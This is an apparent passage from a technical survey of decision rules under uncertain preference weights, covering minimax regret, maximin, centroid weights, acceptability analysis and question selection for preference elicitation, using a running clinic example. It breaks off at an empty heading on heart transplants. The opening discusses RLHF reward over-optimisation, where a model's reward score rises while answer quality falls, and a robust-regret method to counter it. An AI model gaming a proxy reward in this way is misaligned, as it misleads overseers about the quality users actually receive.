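In RLHF, the reward model is only an estimate of what people want. If training optimises the model's score too far, the score keeps rising while the quality of answers falls. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) try to prevent this by minimising the worst regret over reward functions near the estimate. "Wasserstein" refers to the measure of distance between probability distributions over reward functions. For a single prompt, the version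 they use lets an adversary change the scores of the possible answers by up to δ in total.

If the language model gives answer i with probability πᵢ, and the reward model scores that answer rᵢ, the maximum regret is

δ + max (rᵢ − δπᵢ) − Σ πᵢrᵢ,

with the maximum and the sum taken over all answers. The adversary does best by adding the whole of δ to one answer that scores well but that the language model rarely gives.

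Suppose three answers score 2.0, 1.8 and 1.0, and δ = 1. A model that always gives the first answer has a maximum regret of 0.8, because the second could really be worth 2.8. The lowest possible maximum regret is 0.48, which the model reaches by giving the first answer 60 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent. A model that maximised the worst-case value would instead give each of these two answers half the time, even though the first scores higher. Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks all the answers correctly, the regret policy earns at least as much true reward as the worst-case-value policy.

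A real language model has too many possible answers to list, so the training method samples a group of answers to each prompt and adds a bonus to each answer's score based on how likely that answer is to be the adversary's target. As the language model moves away from its starting point, the reward model is likely to become less reliable, and the budget δ grows.

Wang and colleagues tested this on a model with half a billion parameters, using a second reward model as the judge. The table gives the highest improvement during training, averaged over five runs. GRPO and PPO are standard training methods.

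| Method | Peak improvement |
|---|---|
| Regret, with spread-out bonus and growing budget | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Regret, with the bonus on one sampled answer | 1.17 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 |

Regret did much better than worst-case value, but the simpler regret method did worse than ordinary GRPO. The gain over standard training therefore depends on how developers implement the bonus and the budget. No people judged the answers, so the test shows only that the method did better when a different reward model scored them.

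### When an unchosen option changes the choice

The main objection to minimax regret is that the AI's choice can depend on options it doesn't choose. Suppose plan P is worth 6 at one end of the range of weights and 3 at the other, while plan Q is worth 2 and 6. P's maximum regret is 3 and Q's is 4, so the AI picks P. If we add plan R, worth 0 and 9, the maximum regrets become 6 for P, 4 for Q and 6 for R, so the AI switches to Q.

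| Plan | Values at the two ends | Maximum regret without R | Maximum regret with R |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 and 3 | **3** | 6 |
| Q | 2 and 6 | 4 | **4** |
| R | 0 and 9 | – | 6 |

The AI switches from P to Q, although it still doesn't choose R. This switch violates the axiom of *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, as the statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954. Maximin picks P both times.

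The same thing can happen in the clinic. If plan B became impossible, the best plan at w = 0.7 would be C, worth 50. A's maximum regret would fall to 13 and D's to 18, so the AI would switch from D to A. Someone who wanted A could therefore get it by removing B from the options. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms could exploit this when a planner chooses among their projects.

An AI also can't keep one ranking of the options and cross off those that become unavailable. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) explains that regret needs a *choice function*, which gives the chosen options separately for each set of available options. Comparing options in pairs may produce a cycle. In the earlier example with three corners, A is worth 6, 3 and 0, B is worth 0, 6 and 3, and C is worth 3, 0 and 6. Minimax regret picks A over B, B over C and C over A. This can't happen with two corners, because the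 rule then picks the option in each pair with the higher total across the corners.

Defenders reply that the axiom isn't valuable in itself. In *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), Manski cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that decision criteria can't be judged by such axioms without considering the context. Manski adds that what matters is the effect on welfare, and that violating the axiom does not lead to choosing a dominated option. Lotteries can change which options are dominated. In the example, a lottery with a 40 per cent chance of P and a 60 per cent chance of R is worth 2.4 and 6.6 at the two ends, so it dominates Q. But if the AI could use lotteries, minimax regret would pick an equal chance of P and R, with a maximum regret of 3, instead of Q.

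Another reply is that only some options can change the choice. Jörg Stoye's axioms for minimax regret include a weaker form of independence. As Anderson and Zachary explain it, if an existing option is at least as good as a new one in every scenario, adding the new one can't change the choice unless the rule picks the new one. *Maximin Safety* (2015) concludes that minimax regret is immune to the decoy effect, in which people move towards an option after seeing a clearly worse version of it. In the clinic, only a plan that ranks first at one end of the range can affect the maximum regret of the others. The AI should therefore check that the clinic could run A and B, since the other plans' maximum regret is measured against these two.

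Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats violations of independence as a sign that a person perceives ambiguity. If W contained a single weight, minimax regret would pick the option with the highest value, and unchosen options would not affect the choice.

These replies make the dependence easier to accept when the list of options is fixed and drawn up honestly, but they don't solve the problem of someone adding a genuine option just to change the result.

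### Choosing from data, and when to randomise

Econometricians have used minimax regret to choose policies from data since a 2004 paper by Manski. Much of their work concerns whether to replace an existing treatment with a new one. In that work, the unknown is the new treatment's effect rather than a value weight.

*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves that in its setting, partial identification leaves every decision rule undominated, so dominance can't narrow the choice. Maximin keeps the existing treatment whatever the data show, because if the new treatment could be harmful, a rule that sometimes adopts it has a worse worst case than a rule that never does. Slides from cemmap, a London centre for econometric methods, quote the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1951 called maximin "ultra-pessimistic". Minimax regret avoids this pessimism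 by also counting the loss from rejecting a treatment that works.

Regret can also favour randomising. Suppose the new treatment could be worse than the old one by up to L or better by up to U. Adopting it has a maximum regret of L, and rejecting it has a maximum regret of U. If the AI adopts it with probability U/(L + U), the maximum regret falls to

LU/(L + U),

which is lower than both. Stoye (2007), in *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Finite Samples and Missing Outcome Data*, finds that randomising between two rules achieves minimax regret when some outcomes are missing. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* likewise finds that randomising can improve performance under partial identification.

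If the clinic could run only A or B, this formula would give A a probability of 65 per cent and cut the maximum regret from 33 to 21.5. With all five plans available, the best lottery gives D about 95 per cent and B about 5 per cent, and lowers the maximum regret only from 21 to 20. Randomising helps most when there is no good compromise. But the lower figure is an average over the draw, so a draw that selects B could still leave the clinic 62 points behind.

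The guarantee is similarly limited when the AI learns from a sample. Opocher points out that it then covers the average loss over repeated samples, not the loss from the recommendation based on one sample. The worst case can also be implausible, and the data may later rule it out.

Minimax regret uses no probabilities, but when its solution is the equilibrium of a game against an adversary, it is also the best choice on average under some probability distribution. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, suggest judging the worst case by asking whether it is reasonable to act as if that distribution, updated on the data, described the remaining uncertainty. For the clinic's best lottery, the distribution gives w = 0.2 a probability of 32 per cent and w = 0.7 a probability of 68 per cent. If B became impossible, the probabilities would change to 40 and 60 per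 cent, even though the AI had learned nothing new about the director.

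## Choosing by the middle of the range: central weights and priors

In the clinic example, maximin and minimax regret depend only on the plans' values at the two ends of the range. An AI can instead use a weight from the middle. The midpoint between 0.2 and 0.7 is w = 0.45, where plan A is worth 59.5, D 56.5, E 50.8, C 50 and B 45. The AI would therefore pick A, the plan that treats the most patients.

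### Why averaging needs only one weight

To average over the feasible set, the AI needs a *prior*, which is a probability distribution over the feasible weights. It then picks the option with the highest expected value. Salo and Hämäläinen find this rule conceptually appealing but warn that eliciting the probabilities can take a major effort. When value is a weighted sum, much of that effort is unnecessary, because

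E[V(x; w)] = E[w₁]v₁(x) + … + E[wₙ]vₙ(x) = V(x; E[w]).

An option's average value over the prior is thus the same as its value at the mean weights, so the AI needs to know only the prior's mean, not its shape. For example, a uniform prior from 0.2 to 0.7 and a prior that puts equal probability on 0.2 and 0.7 both have a mean of 0.45, so both lead to plan A.

If the feasible set is convex, it contains the mean weight, so the option with the highest average score is best at some feasible weight. Averaging therefore never picks C, the plan that maximin chose, because C isn't best at any feasible weight. A lottery over plans can't score higher than the best single plan, because averaging evaluates them all at one weight, the mean.

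The shortcut fails if weights and scores vary together. Suppose an epidemic would lower the number of patients plan D can treat and also raise the weight the director puts on treating them. The AI would then have to multiply weight by score in each case and average the results, which gives a lower figure than multiplying the average weight by the average score.

### Finding the middle with three or more criteria

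With more than two criteria, the usual middle point is the *centroid*, the mean of a uniform prior over the feasible set. If people have only ranked the criteria, a formula that Danielson (2023), in *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA*, attributes to a 1992 paper by F. H. Barron gives the centroid exactly:

wᵢ = (1/n)(1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n),

where i is the criterion's place in the ranking and n is the number of criteria. These are the *rank-order-centroid* weights. Suppose the clinic adds short journeys as a third criterion, and the director ranks patients treated first, fairness second and short journeys third. The weights are

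w₁ = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 0.611,
w₂ = (1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 0.278,
w₃ = (1/3)/3 = 0.111.

The formula averages the corners of the feasible set, which are (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Sarabando and Dias explain what happens with ties in *Simple procedures of choice in multicriteria problems without precise information*. If the director says that fairness and short journeys deserve equal weight, the corner (1/2, 1/2, 0) is no longer feasible, and the other two average to (0.667, 0.167, 0.167). This raises the weight on patients treated, even though the director has said nothing new about patients.

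For other feasible sets, the average of the corners may not be the centroid. If a further answer cuts a small piece off one corner of a triangle, two corners close together replace it, and the average shifts towards them. The AI can avoid this by averaging many weights drawn at random from the set.

The *central value rule* scores each option by the midpoint between its lowest and highest value. In the clinic, this gives the same numbers as w = 0.45, but with three criteria it can lead to a different choice than centroid weights. Under the director's ranking, a plan that scores 100 on patients treated and 0 on everything else is worth 100, 50 and 33.3 at the three corners. The midpoint of its range is 66.7, but its value at the centroid is 61.1. A plan that scores 64 on all three criteria would rank below the first plan under the central value rule but above it under centroid weights.

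### How often each plan comes first

*Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis* (SMAA) draws weights at random from the prior, ranks the options under each draw and counts how often each option takes each place. The share of draws in which an option comes first is its *acceptability index*. With 10,000 draws, an estimated share of 60 per cent is usually within one percentage point of the true share.

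The clinic's example is simple enough to work out without sampling. Under a uniform prior, A is best on 60 per cent of the range, B on 32 per cent and D on 8 per cent.

How often a plan comes first does not determine its average. B is best on nearly a third of the range but has the lowest average of the five plans. D has the second-highest average even though it is rarely best, because it comes first or second on 93 per cent of the range. A has the highest average but comes last on 26 per cent of the range.

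*Group Decision Making with Incomplete Information* (2016) traces the idea of measuring such shares to work from the 1970s and 1980s. It treats the shares as probabilities only when assuming a uniform distribution.

Other summaries use the same draws. A *pairwise winning index* is the share of weights at which one option beats another. In the clinic, A beats D on 60 per cent of the range and beats B on 65 per cent. *Scoring from Pairwise Winning Indices* (2021) turns these indices into a single score for each option. Danielson describes a measure by Mazurek and Strzałka of how far the weights can move before an option loses first place. A can withstand a shift of 0.15 from the middle of the part of the range where it is best, compared with 0.08 for B and 0.02 for D.

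### Simulated decisions

Most of the evidence for central weights comes from simulations. Sarabando and Dias generated 5,000 random problems for each of 15 sizes, with 5, 10 or 15 criteria and between 5 and 50 options. For each problem, they

1. drew every score at random between 0 and 1, then stretched each criterion's scale so that its worst score was 0 and its best was 1;
2. drew "true" weights uniformly from all the weights that fit a ranking of the criteria;
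3. applied each rule to the scores and the ranking, without the true weights;
4. checked whether the rule had picked the option that was best at the true weights.

Averaged over the 15 sizes, the results were:

| Rule | Picked the truly best option |
|---|---|
| Rank-order-centroid weights | 81.5% |
| Maximin | 67.0% |
| Minimax regret | 64.2% |
| Central value rule | 62.7% |

Centroid weights picked one of the two best options in at least 90 per cent of cases. All four rules did worse as the number of options grew. Adding criteria slightly helped centroid weights and hurt the other three rules. The central value rule was the best of those three with five criteria and the worst with ten or fifteen.

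Sarabando and Dias also tested the tolerance rules described earlier, which can keep several options. They recommend a tolerance of 0.10, or 10 points on the clinic's scale. In 17 to 44 per cent of cases, depending on problem size, one or two options were quasi-optimal, meaning within the tolerance of the best at every feasible weight. When such options existed, the truly best option was among them more than 90 per cent of the time. Removing quasi-dominated options almost always cut the list by more than three quarters, and it kept the best option in over 90 per cent of cases for all but one problem size.

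They therefore suggest keeping the quasi-optimal options if there are any, and otherwise removing the quasi-dominated ones. In the clinic, this leaves A, B and D. Unlike centroid weights, these rules limit how much value the AI could lose by stopping there, at least when a quasi-optimal option exists.

Centroid weights have mostly done well in other simulations too. Barron and Barrett (1996), in *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights*, compared three formulas for turning rankings into weights. All three did surprisingly well, and the centroid was the most accurate. Ahn and Park (2008), in *Comparing methods for multiattribute decision making with ordinal weights*, tested rules that score each option by how strongly it dominates the others. Approximate weights such as the centroid found the best option more often, but dominance scores can handle any linear limits on the weights,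 including mixtures of rankings and bounds.

The central value rule has a better record when judged by average loss. In *Preference Ratios in Multiattribute Evaluation (PRIME)*, Salo and Hämäläinen (2001) simulated a method that uses bounds on ratios instead of rankings. In their later survey, they conclude that rules based on central values tend to have the lowest expected loss, but that this depends on assumptions such as no correlation among the options.

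*Deriving rankings from incomplete preference information* (Vetschera, 2017) compared rankings built from the whole feasible set with rankings built from one weight vector. The differences in performance were small but statistically significant. The methods also differed in how likely additional information was to make the result worse.

This can happen in the clinic even when the new information is correct. Suppose the true weight is 0.52. If the AI uses the midpoint of the range from 0.2 to 0.7, it chooses A, which is worth 53.2 at the true weight. If the director then says, correctly, that w is at least 0.5, the midpoint moves to 0.6 and the AI switches to B, which is worth only 52.

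### What the simulations reward

Sarabando and Dias's simulations favored centroid weights because they drew the true weights from a uniform distribution over the feasible set, and the centroid is the mean of that distribution. Since value is linear in the weights, it follows without simulation that no other rule using the same information can have a higher average value.

We also know before running the simulations that choosing the option with the highest acceptability index is the rule most likely to find the best option. The index is the probability that an option is best under the distribution that generated the weights. The simulations do show how much the rules differ, but only for people whose weights follow that distribution.

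Hit rates and average losses also leave out what maximin and minimax regret are meant to achieve. In the table of comparison studies by Chergui and Jiménez-Martín (2024), in *On Ordinal Information-Based Weighting Methods and Comparison Analyses*, hit rates, rank correlations and average losses are the usual measures in simulations. For the clinic, a uniform prior gives these results:

| Rule | Plan | Chance of being best | Average regret | Maximum regret | Lowest value |
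|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central weights | A | **60%** | **5.8** | 33 | 37 |
| Minimax regret | D | 8% | 8.8 | **21** | 49 |
| Maximin | C | 0% | 15.3 | 32 | **50** |

Maximin would never score a hit here, but it does choose the option with the best worst case, as it is designed to. Central weights would rank last on both of the measures in the last two columns.

A third limitation is that these simulations gave the rules only a ranking of the criteria. A ranking allows the top criterion to have all the weight. Worst-case rules have to account for this extreme, even though it is rare when the weights come from a uniform distribution. Bounds like the director's would exclude it. Sarabando and Dias warn that centroid weights may lose some of their appeal under general linear constraints, while the tolerance rules might not.

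The main tests also used exact scores for the options on each criterion. When only the order of the options on each criterion was known, the hit rate of centroid weights fell from 76–88 per cent to 70–78 per cent.

### Where the true weights come from

Danielson and Ekenberg (2016), in *A Robustness Study of State-of-the-Art Surrogate Weights for MCDM*, tested how much the results depend on the way researchers generate the true weights. One method they used divides 100 points among the criteria, with every division equally likely. The other gives each criterion its own random number between 0 and 100, then rescales the numbers to add up to 1.

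Drawing a number for each criterion independently and uniformly between 0 and 100 gives more even weights than the centroid does. With three criteria, the largest, middle and smallest numbers average 75, 50 and 25. Dividing each average by their total gives the *rank-sum* weights of 0.5, 0.333 and 0.167, compared with the centroid's 0.611, 0.278 and 0.111.

Danielson and Ekenberg simulated two million decisions. The table compares centroid weights with *sum-reciprocal* weights. The sum-reciprocal formula gives the criterion ranked i-th out of n a weight proportional to 1/i + (n + 1 − i)/n, so three criteria get weights of 0.522, 0.304 and 0.174.

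| Criteria and options | Centroid, fixed total | Centroid, independent numbers | Sum reciprocal, fixed total | Sum reciprocal, independent numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 90.2% | 87.3% | 89.3% | 89.1% |
| 6 and 6 | 84.8% | 80.1% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| 12 and 12 | 83.4% | 73.4% | 80.2% | 81.7% |

Centroid weights won at all three problem sizes when the true weights were drawn to add up to a fixed total, but lost at all three when the true weights were drawn as independent numbers. With 12 criteria and 12 options, their hit rate fell by 10 points. Danielson and Ekenberg use this difference in how weights are drawn to explain why a 2002 study by Roberts and Goodwin found that rank-sum weights did better than centroid weights.

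Adding information about how much more important some attributes were than others raised the hit rate more than changing the formula did. Averaged over both ways of generating weights, the hit rate was 81.3 per cent for the centroid and 82.8 per cent for sum reciprocal. It rose to 86.9 per cent with a version of sum reciprocal that also uses statements such as "slightly more important" or "much more important". However, those statements were free of error in the simulation. Jia, Fischer and Dyer (1998), in *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error*, added random errors to people's judgements and found that ratio judgements still beat rankings in some conditions.

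Burk and Nehring (2023), in *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis*, tested eight formulas more directly by comparing them with a large sample of weights elicited in real decisions. The sum reciprocal formula came closest on average. A formula that makes each weight 0.716 times the one ranked above it did equally well on three of the four measures. Centroid weights did relatively poorly.

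This is evidence that people state more even weights than a uniform prior implies, but it is weaker evidence about which formula leads to good decisions. The splitting and scaling biases described earlier may make stated weights more even than people's preferences, and an error in the weights may not change the choice. According to Danielson, the 2024 review by Chergui and Jiménez-Martín found several outstanding methods for rankings but no single best one.

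### One range, several uniform priors

A uniform prior treats all the feasible weights alike. Danielson connects it with the *principle of insufficient reason*, which gives possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. Its neutrality depends on how the trade-off is written, because a prior that is uniform for one way of writing it is not uniform for another.

Instead of the weight w, an analyst could use the exchange rate w/(1 − w), which runs from 0.25 to 2.33 in the clinic. If every ratio in that range is equally likely, the mean weight is

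E[w] = 1 − ln(3.333/1.25)/(2.333 − 0.25) = 0.529.

At that weight, D is worth 54.1, B 52.9 and A 52.4, so the AI picks D instead of A. The table also includes the reverse ratio and the independent numbers from Danielson and Ekenberg's simulations, limited to the director's range.

| Uniform over | Mean weight | Choice by average | A best | D best | B best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight w | 0.450 | A | 60% | 8% | 32% |
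| Ratio w/(1 − w) | 0.529 | D | 36% | 8% | 56% |
| Ratio (1 − w)/w | 0.351 | A | 84% | 4% | 12% |
| Independent numbers, rescaled | 0.467 | A | 57% | 11% | 32% |

In the second row, D has the highest average, but B is best seven times as often, so an AI that chose by acceptability would pick B.

The unit of value matters too, as it did for regret. If the AI measures value in points of patients treated, it needs the mean of the ratio w/(1 − w). With a uniform prior over that ratio, the mean is 1.29. B is worth 129 points, D 122 and A 113, so the AI picks B. An analyst can therefore get A, B or D from the same two answers without using a prior that looks biased.

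### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians, who express all uncertainty as probabilities, can reply that choosing without a prior still involves a judgement about the weights. With weights that add up to 1, D has the highest expected value only if the mean weight is between 0.5 and 0.538. An AI that picks D by minimax regret acts as if it believed the mean was in that range, although nobody has argued for such a narrow range. No prior gives C the highest expected value. On this view, it would be better to state a prior openly so that people can dispute it.

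The judgement may also be easier than it looks, because the director only needs to say whether the mean weight is above or below 0.5 to choose between A and D. If directors of similar clinics have mostly put a weight of about 0.4 on fairness, that is a reason for a lower mean. The AI can use this evidence in a worst-case rule only by turning it into a limit on the feasible set.

A prior also handles mistaken answers well. Suppose every weight from 0 to 1 was equally likely at first, and each of the director's two answers had an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong. Weights outside the range from 0.2 to 0.7 then have a total probability of 10 per cent, the mean weight is 0.46, and the AI still picks A. Under minimax regret, returning those weights to the feasible set would change the choice from D to C.

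These replies are convincing when one person has a true weight and there is some evidence about where it lies, but less so when the range covers people who disagree, because the probabilities then become shares of influence over the decision. *Group Decision Making with Incomplete Information* multiplies each member's value by that member's share and adds up the results. If the nurses and the finance office have equal shares, the weight is 0.45 and the AI chooses plan A, the nurses' least favourite of the five. It would keep choosing A until the nurses had 60 per cent of the influence, and data about people's preferences cannot show whether they should have that much.

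### When a rough weight is good enough

Much of this dispute would matter little if options that are best at slightly different weights were nearly equal in value. Sarabando and Dias cite work by the decision analyst Ward Edwards and colleagues, who argued that rough weights give results not much worse than carefully elicited weights do. This is because value often changes slowly near the best choice as the weights change, a property called the *flat maximum*.

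For two criteria, the possible loss is easy to bound. Suppose the AI picks option x because it is best at an estimate w₀, but the true weight is w and option y is best there. Since y was no better than x at w₀,

loss ≤ |w − w₀| × |slope of y − slope of x|,

where an option's slope is its fairness score minus its score for patients treated. The slopes are −90 for A, 100 for B, −30 for D and −16 for E. In a choice between D and E, an error of 0.05 in the weight can cost at most 0.7 points. In a choice between A and B, it can cost up to 9.5.

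The maximum is therefore flat when the options are similar, or when those that score well on one criterion also score well on the others. The argument that weights hardly matter developed largely in statistics, for predictions from several measurements, which often rise and fall together. It applies less to decisions made after screening. Once an AI has removed the options that are worse on everything, choosing between those that remain means giving up some of one good to gain more of another, as with the clinic's plans.

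In the clinic example, choosing the best option at w = 0.45 loses nothing if the true weight is 0.5, 4.5 points if it is 0.55 and 33 points if it is 0.7. The maximum is flat only near the estimate, where small errors in the weight lose few points. That flatness also supports choosing D, which scores 3 points less than A at w = 0.45 but has a maximum regret 12 points lower.

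## Choosing which question to ask

If the clinic's director has time for another question, the AI can use the answer to narrow the range of weights. This is only useful if it helps the AI choose a better plan, so the AI should judge a question by its likely effect on that choice rather than by how much of the range it would remove.

### What an answer changes

Under minimax regret, the AI would pick plan D, which could fall up to 21 points short of the best plan. It could cut this worst regret to 5 points or less by first asking whether the director would give up 50 points of patients treated for 50 points of fairness. If the answer is no, w is at most 0.5, and plan A is best at every remaining weight. If the answer is yes, w is at least 0.5, and the AI would pick plan B, which falls at most 5 points short.

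Suppose the AI instead asks whether the director would give up 30 points on patients treated to gain 70 on fairness, which tests whether w is above 0.3. If the director says no, the answer again settles the choice on A. If the director says yes, w could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. D is still the minimax regret choice over that range, and it can score 21 points less than B.

The table compares four questions. Each column assumes the answer that is less helpful on that measure.

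| Is w above… | Share of the range removed | Worst regret afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20% | 21 |
| 0.45 | 50% | 14.5 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 5 |
| 0.526 | 35% | 1.6 |

The question at 0.45 is certain to remove half the range, but it can leave nearly three times as much regret as the question at 0.5. The best single question is at 0.526, the weight at which plans A and B are equally good. To ask it, the AI only has to show the director A and B and ask which is better. The remaining 1.6 points of regret are D's lead over both plans at that weight.

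If the director answers two questions, comparing A with D and D with B, the AI will know which of the three is best. The range might still run from 0.2 to 0.5, but narrowing it further could not improve the choice among these five plans.

An AI that averages over the range would also prefer the question at 0.5 to the one at 0.3. With a uniform prior, the question at 0.5 raises the expected value by 5.6 points, because a yes would switch the choice from A to B. The question at 0.3 doesn't raise it, because after a yes the mean weight would be 0.5, where A still ties for first place.

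### Large gaps and influential rewards

An AI that acts over many steps may have hundreds of unknown rewards, so it has to decide which one to ask about. Regan and Boutilier tested two ways of deciding. In both, the AI starts with a lower and an upper bound on r(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s. It asks a person whether the reward is at least b, the midpoint of the bounds, so either answer halves the interval. The person doesn't have to think in numbers, because the question can be turned into a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble.

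The simpler method, *halve largest gap*, asks about the reward with the widest interval:

choose (s, a) to maximise Δ(s, a) = upper bound − lower bound.

The *current solution* method also considers whether the reward matters for the decision:

1. Compute the minimax regret policy f and the rival policy g that beats it by most in the worst case.
2. For each reward, multiply the gap by how often f takes that action in that state, and do the same for g.
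3. Ask about the reward with the largest product, max{f(s, a)Δ(s, a), g(s, a)Δ(s, a)}.
4. Update the bounds and repeat.

Suppose one reward has a gap of 10, but f and g collect it 0.1 times on average. Another has a gap of 4, and f collects it twice. Halving the largest gap would mean asking about the first reward. The current solution method selects the second, because 4 × 2 = 8 is larger than 10 × 0.1 = 1. If neither policy collects a reward, learning more about it cannot reduce the regret of f against g.

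Regan and Boutilier tested the methods on 20 random problems, each with ten states and five actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. A program answered every question correctly using a hidden reward function. With the current solution method, the worst regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, proving the policy optimal. At that point, the intervals still had 67.8 per cent of their original total length. Halving the largest gap cut the total length further, to 15.6 per cent, but reduced regret more slowly.

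The program asked nothing about most rewards and up to eight questions about a few influential ones. It had a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions, and needed the rest mainly to prove that the policy was good.

The researchers also ran both methods with maximin policies in place of minimax regret policies. Minimax regret with current solution questions did better than either maximin version, even when the researchers judged policies by their worst-case value, except in the first few rounds. A second test, which allocated computing resources between two servers, had 900 unknown rewards. With minimax regret, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered 12 per cent of the rewards on average. Questions based on maximin covered 68 per cent.

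These results are strong evidence that an AI doesn't need to resolve most of its uncertainty, but a hundred questions would be too many for most people. The program also never answered incorrectly, and incorrect answers could remove the true reward function from the feasible set.

Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, add a stopping rule and speed up the repeated calculations. MDPs, or Markov decision processes, are the standard model for decisions over many steps. Their program starts from a partial list of policies, as in the approximation described earlier. After each answer, it drops policies that can no longer be best, freeing computing time to add others. It stops asking when the worst regret falls below a threshold the developer chooses. Because the list is incomplete, the calculated regret may be too low by up to ε, the most value the missing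 policies could add. A developer who wants to guarantee that the true regret is below the threshold should therefore have the program stop only when the calculated regret plus ε is below it.

### Planning the questions and the choice together

The current solution method is a rule of thumb for picking the next question. Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, instead treat the questions and the final choice as one optimisation problem. If the AI must fix all its questions in advance, the problem has four stages:

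1. The AI chooses K questions, each comparing two options.
2. An opponent gives the least helpful answers that fit some feasible weight.
3. The AI chooses an option, knowing the answers.
4. The opponent chooses the worst weight that fits the answers.

For maximin, the AI solves

max over questions, min over answers, max over options, min over weights of V(x; w).

For minimax regret, each max becomes a min and each min a max, and regret replaces value.

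The best question can depend on the decision rule. Suppose the clinic's AI may ask the director to compare one pair of plans. Under minimax regret, it should ask about A and B, which leaves at most 1.6 points of regret. Under maximin, it should ask about B and D, which raises the guaranteed value from 50 to 53.8, whereas asking about A and B would raise it only to 52.6. Vayanos and colleagues found the same dependence in simulations. Questions and choices planned for minimax regret gave a normalised worst regret of 0.53, compared with 0.58 for those planned for maximin. Those planned for maximin gave a higher worst-case value, 0.84 compared with 0.75.

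**When maximin gives no reason to ask.** Vayanos and colleagues prove that if the set of options is convex, no question can raise the worst-case value. Allowing lotteries over the clinic's plans makes the set convex. The lottery between D and B already guarantees an average of 53.8, whatever the weight. Asking the director for the exact weight can't raise that guarantee, because the answer might be 0.538, where no plan is worth more than 53.8. Asking would help at most other weights. At w = 0.2, for example, the AI could switch to A, which is worth 82. Maximin doesn't count this gain because it depends only on the worst case. Minimax regret does count it, because even the best lottery can fall 20 points short of the best plan before the director answers, and knowing the weight reduces that shortfall to zero.

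Planning several questions at once takes a lot of computation, because ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible patterns of answers and the AI needs a recommendation for each. Vayanos and colleagues generate the patterns only as needed, and finding ten questions took a little over two hours on average. If the AI can hear each answer before choosing the next question, they choose each question as if it were the last. This takes less than a second per question, but it can miss a question that is useful only in combination with a later one.

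They tested the shortcut on randomly generated options and 50 simulated people. On their scale, 0 is the worst-case value with no questions and 1 is the worst-case value when the weights are known. After ten questions, the lowest guaranteed value for any of the simulated people averaged 0.91, compared with 0.54 for random questions and between 0.25 and 0.50 for four published methods.

This measure favours a method designed to maximise guaranteed value. The methods were closer when the researchers checked where the recommended option ranked under each person's true weights. After ten questions, the average rank was 4.3 with the robust method, 4.0 with a method by Sauré and Vielma that updates probabilities, and 7.1 with random questions.

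### From simulated answers to real people

Vayanos and colleagues developed the method with housing for homeless people in Los Angeles in mind. The USC Center for Artificial Intelligence in Society's *Preference Elicitation for Decision Making Assistance in Social Work-Related Interventions* describes the aim as learning how much efficiency policymakers would give up for fairness or transparency. For each question, policymakers compare two slightly different options and may say they are indifferent.

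For a case study, the researchers used the records of 22,165 homeless adults from 16 local systems of care to estimate how 25 allocation policies would perform. They scored each policy on 17 attributes covering effectiveness, fairness to different groups and ease of interpretation. Simulated decision-makers then answered the questions. After seven, the method always recommended the best of the 25 policies if the answers were consistent, and one of the top six if they were not.

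This test used real policy data but simulated preferences. The researchers planned to ask the agency's policymakers the questions later. In a separate qualitative study, *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025), policymakers in Los Angeles welcomed the idea of an AI matching tool that would work alongside human decision-makers, but they disagreed on its design.

The method has also been tested with real people. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm* (2023) reports an experiment in which 193 workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk compared policies for allocating scarce critical care to COVID-19 patients. The robust method outperformed random questions by 21 per cent on the utility of the policies it recommended. This suggests that some of the advantage found in simulations holds when real people answer the questions, although the participants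 had no responsibility for allocating care.

### Learning weights for later decisions

Questions chosen for one set of options may be less useful when the options change. Suppose the director has said that w is at most 0.5, so plan A has no regret. A sixth plan then becomes available, with 60 points for fairness and 80 for patients treated. At w = 0.5 the new plan is worth 70 and A is worth 55, so A's worst regret rises from 0 to 15. An AI that expects new plans has a reason to learn the weight itself.

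Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, take this approach because the policies available for allocating donor hearts change with the supply of donors, the patients and clinical practice. Their first phase is a *cutting-plane* method:

1. Find the *analytic centre* of the feasible set, the point that maximises the product of the distances to its boundaries.
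2. Construct two hypothetical outcomes that are equally good at the central weights and differ in the direction where the weights are most uncertain.
3. Ask which outcome is better, and remove the weights that disagree with the answer.
4. Repeat until the set is small enough.

Each answer cuts the set along a plane through the centre, apart from a small margin for error. In the clinic, the first cut would be at about w = 0.46. Because the method doesn't depend on which plans are available, that cut could leave a regret of 12.6 points, eight times as much as could remain after asking the director to compare A and B.

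The cutting-plane method has no guaranteed limit on the number of questions, so after 30 questions the researchers switch to a second phase, called *sieving*, if the set is still too large. The program lists millions of hypothetical outcomes, constructed so that a person's favourite has the same proportions as their weights. The person ranks a small random sample by comparing pairs. The ranking rules out many other outcomes as the favourite, and the program removes them without asking about them. The expected number of questions then has a known upper limit, as long as the answers are correct.

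In simulations with six criteria, sieving alone took more than 100 questions to reach high precision, and cutting planes took up to about 50. The combined method took fewer questions than either of these or a method based on minimax regret. Attribute-wise binary search needed about as many questions as the combined method, but the combined method had 30 per cent less error when the simulated people made mistakes.

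### Weights for heart transplants

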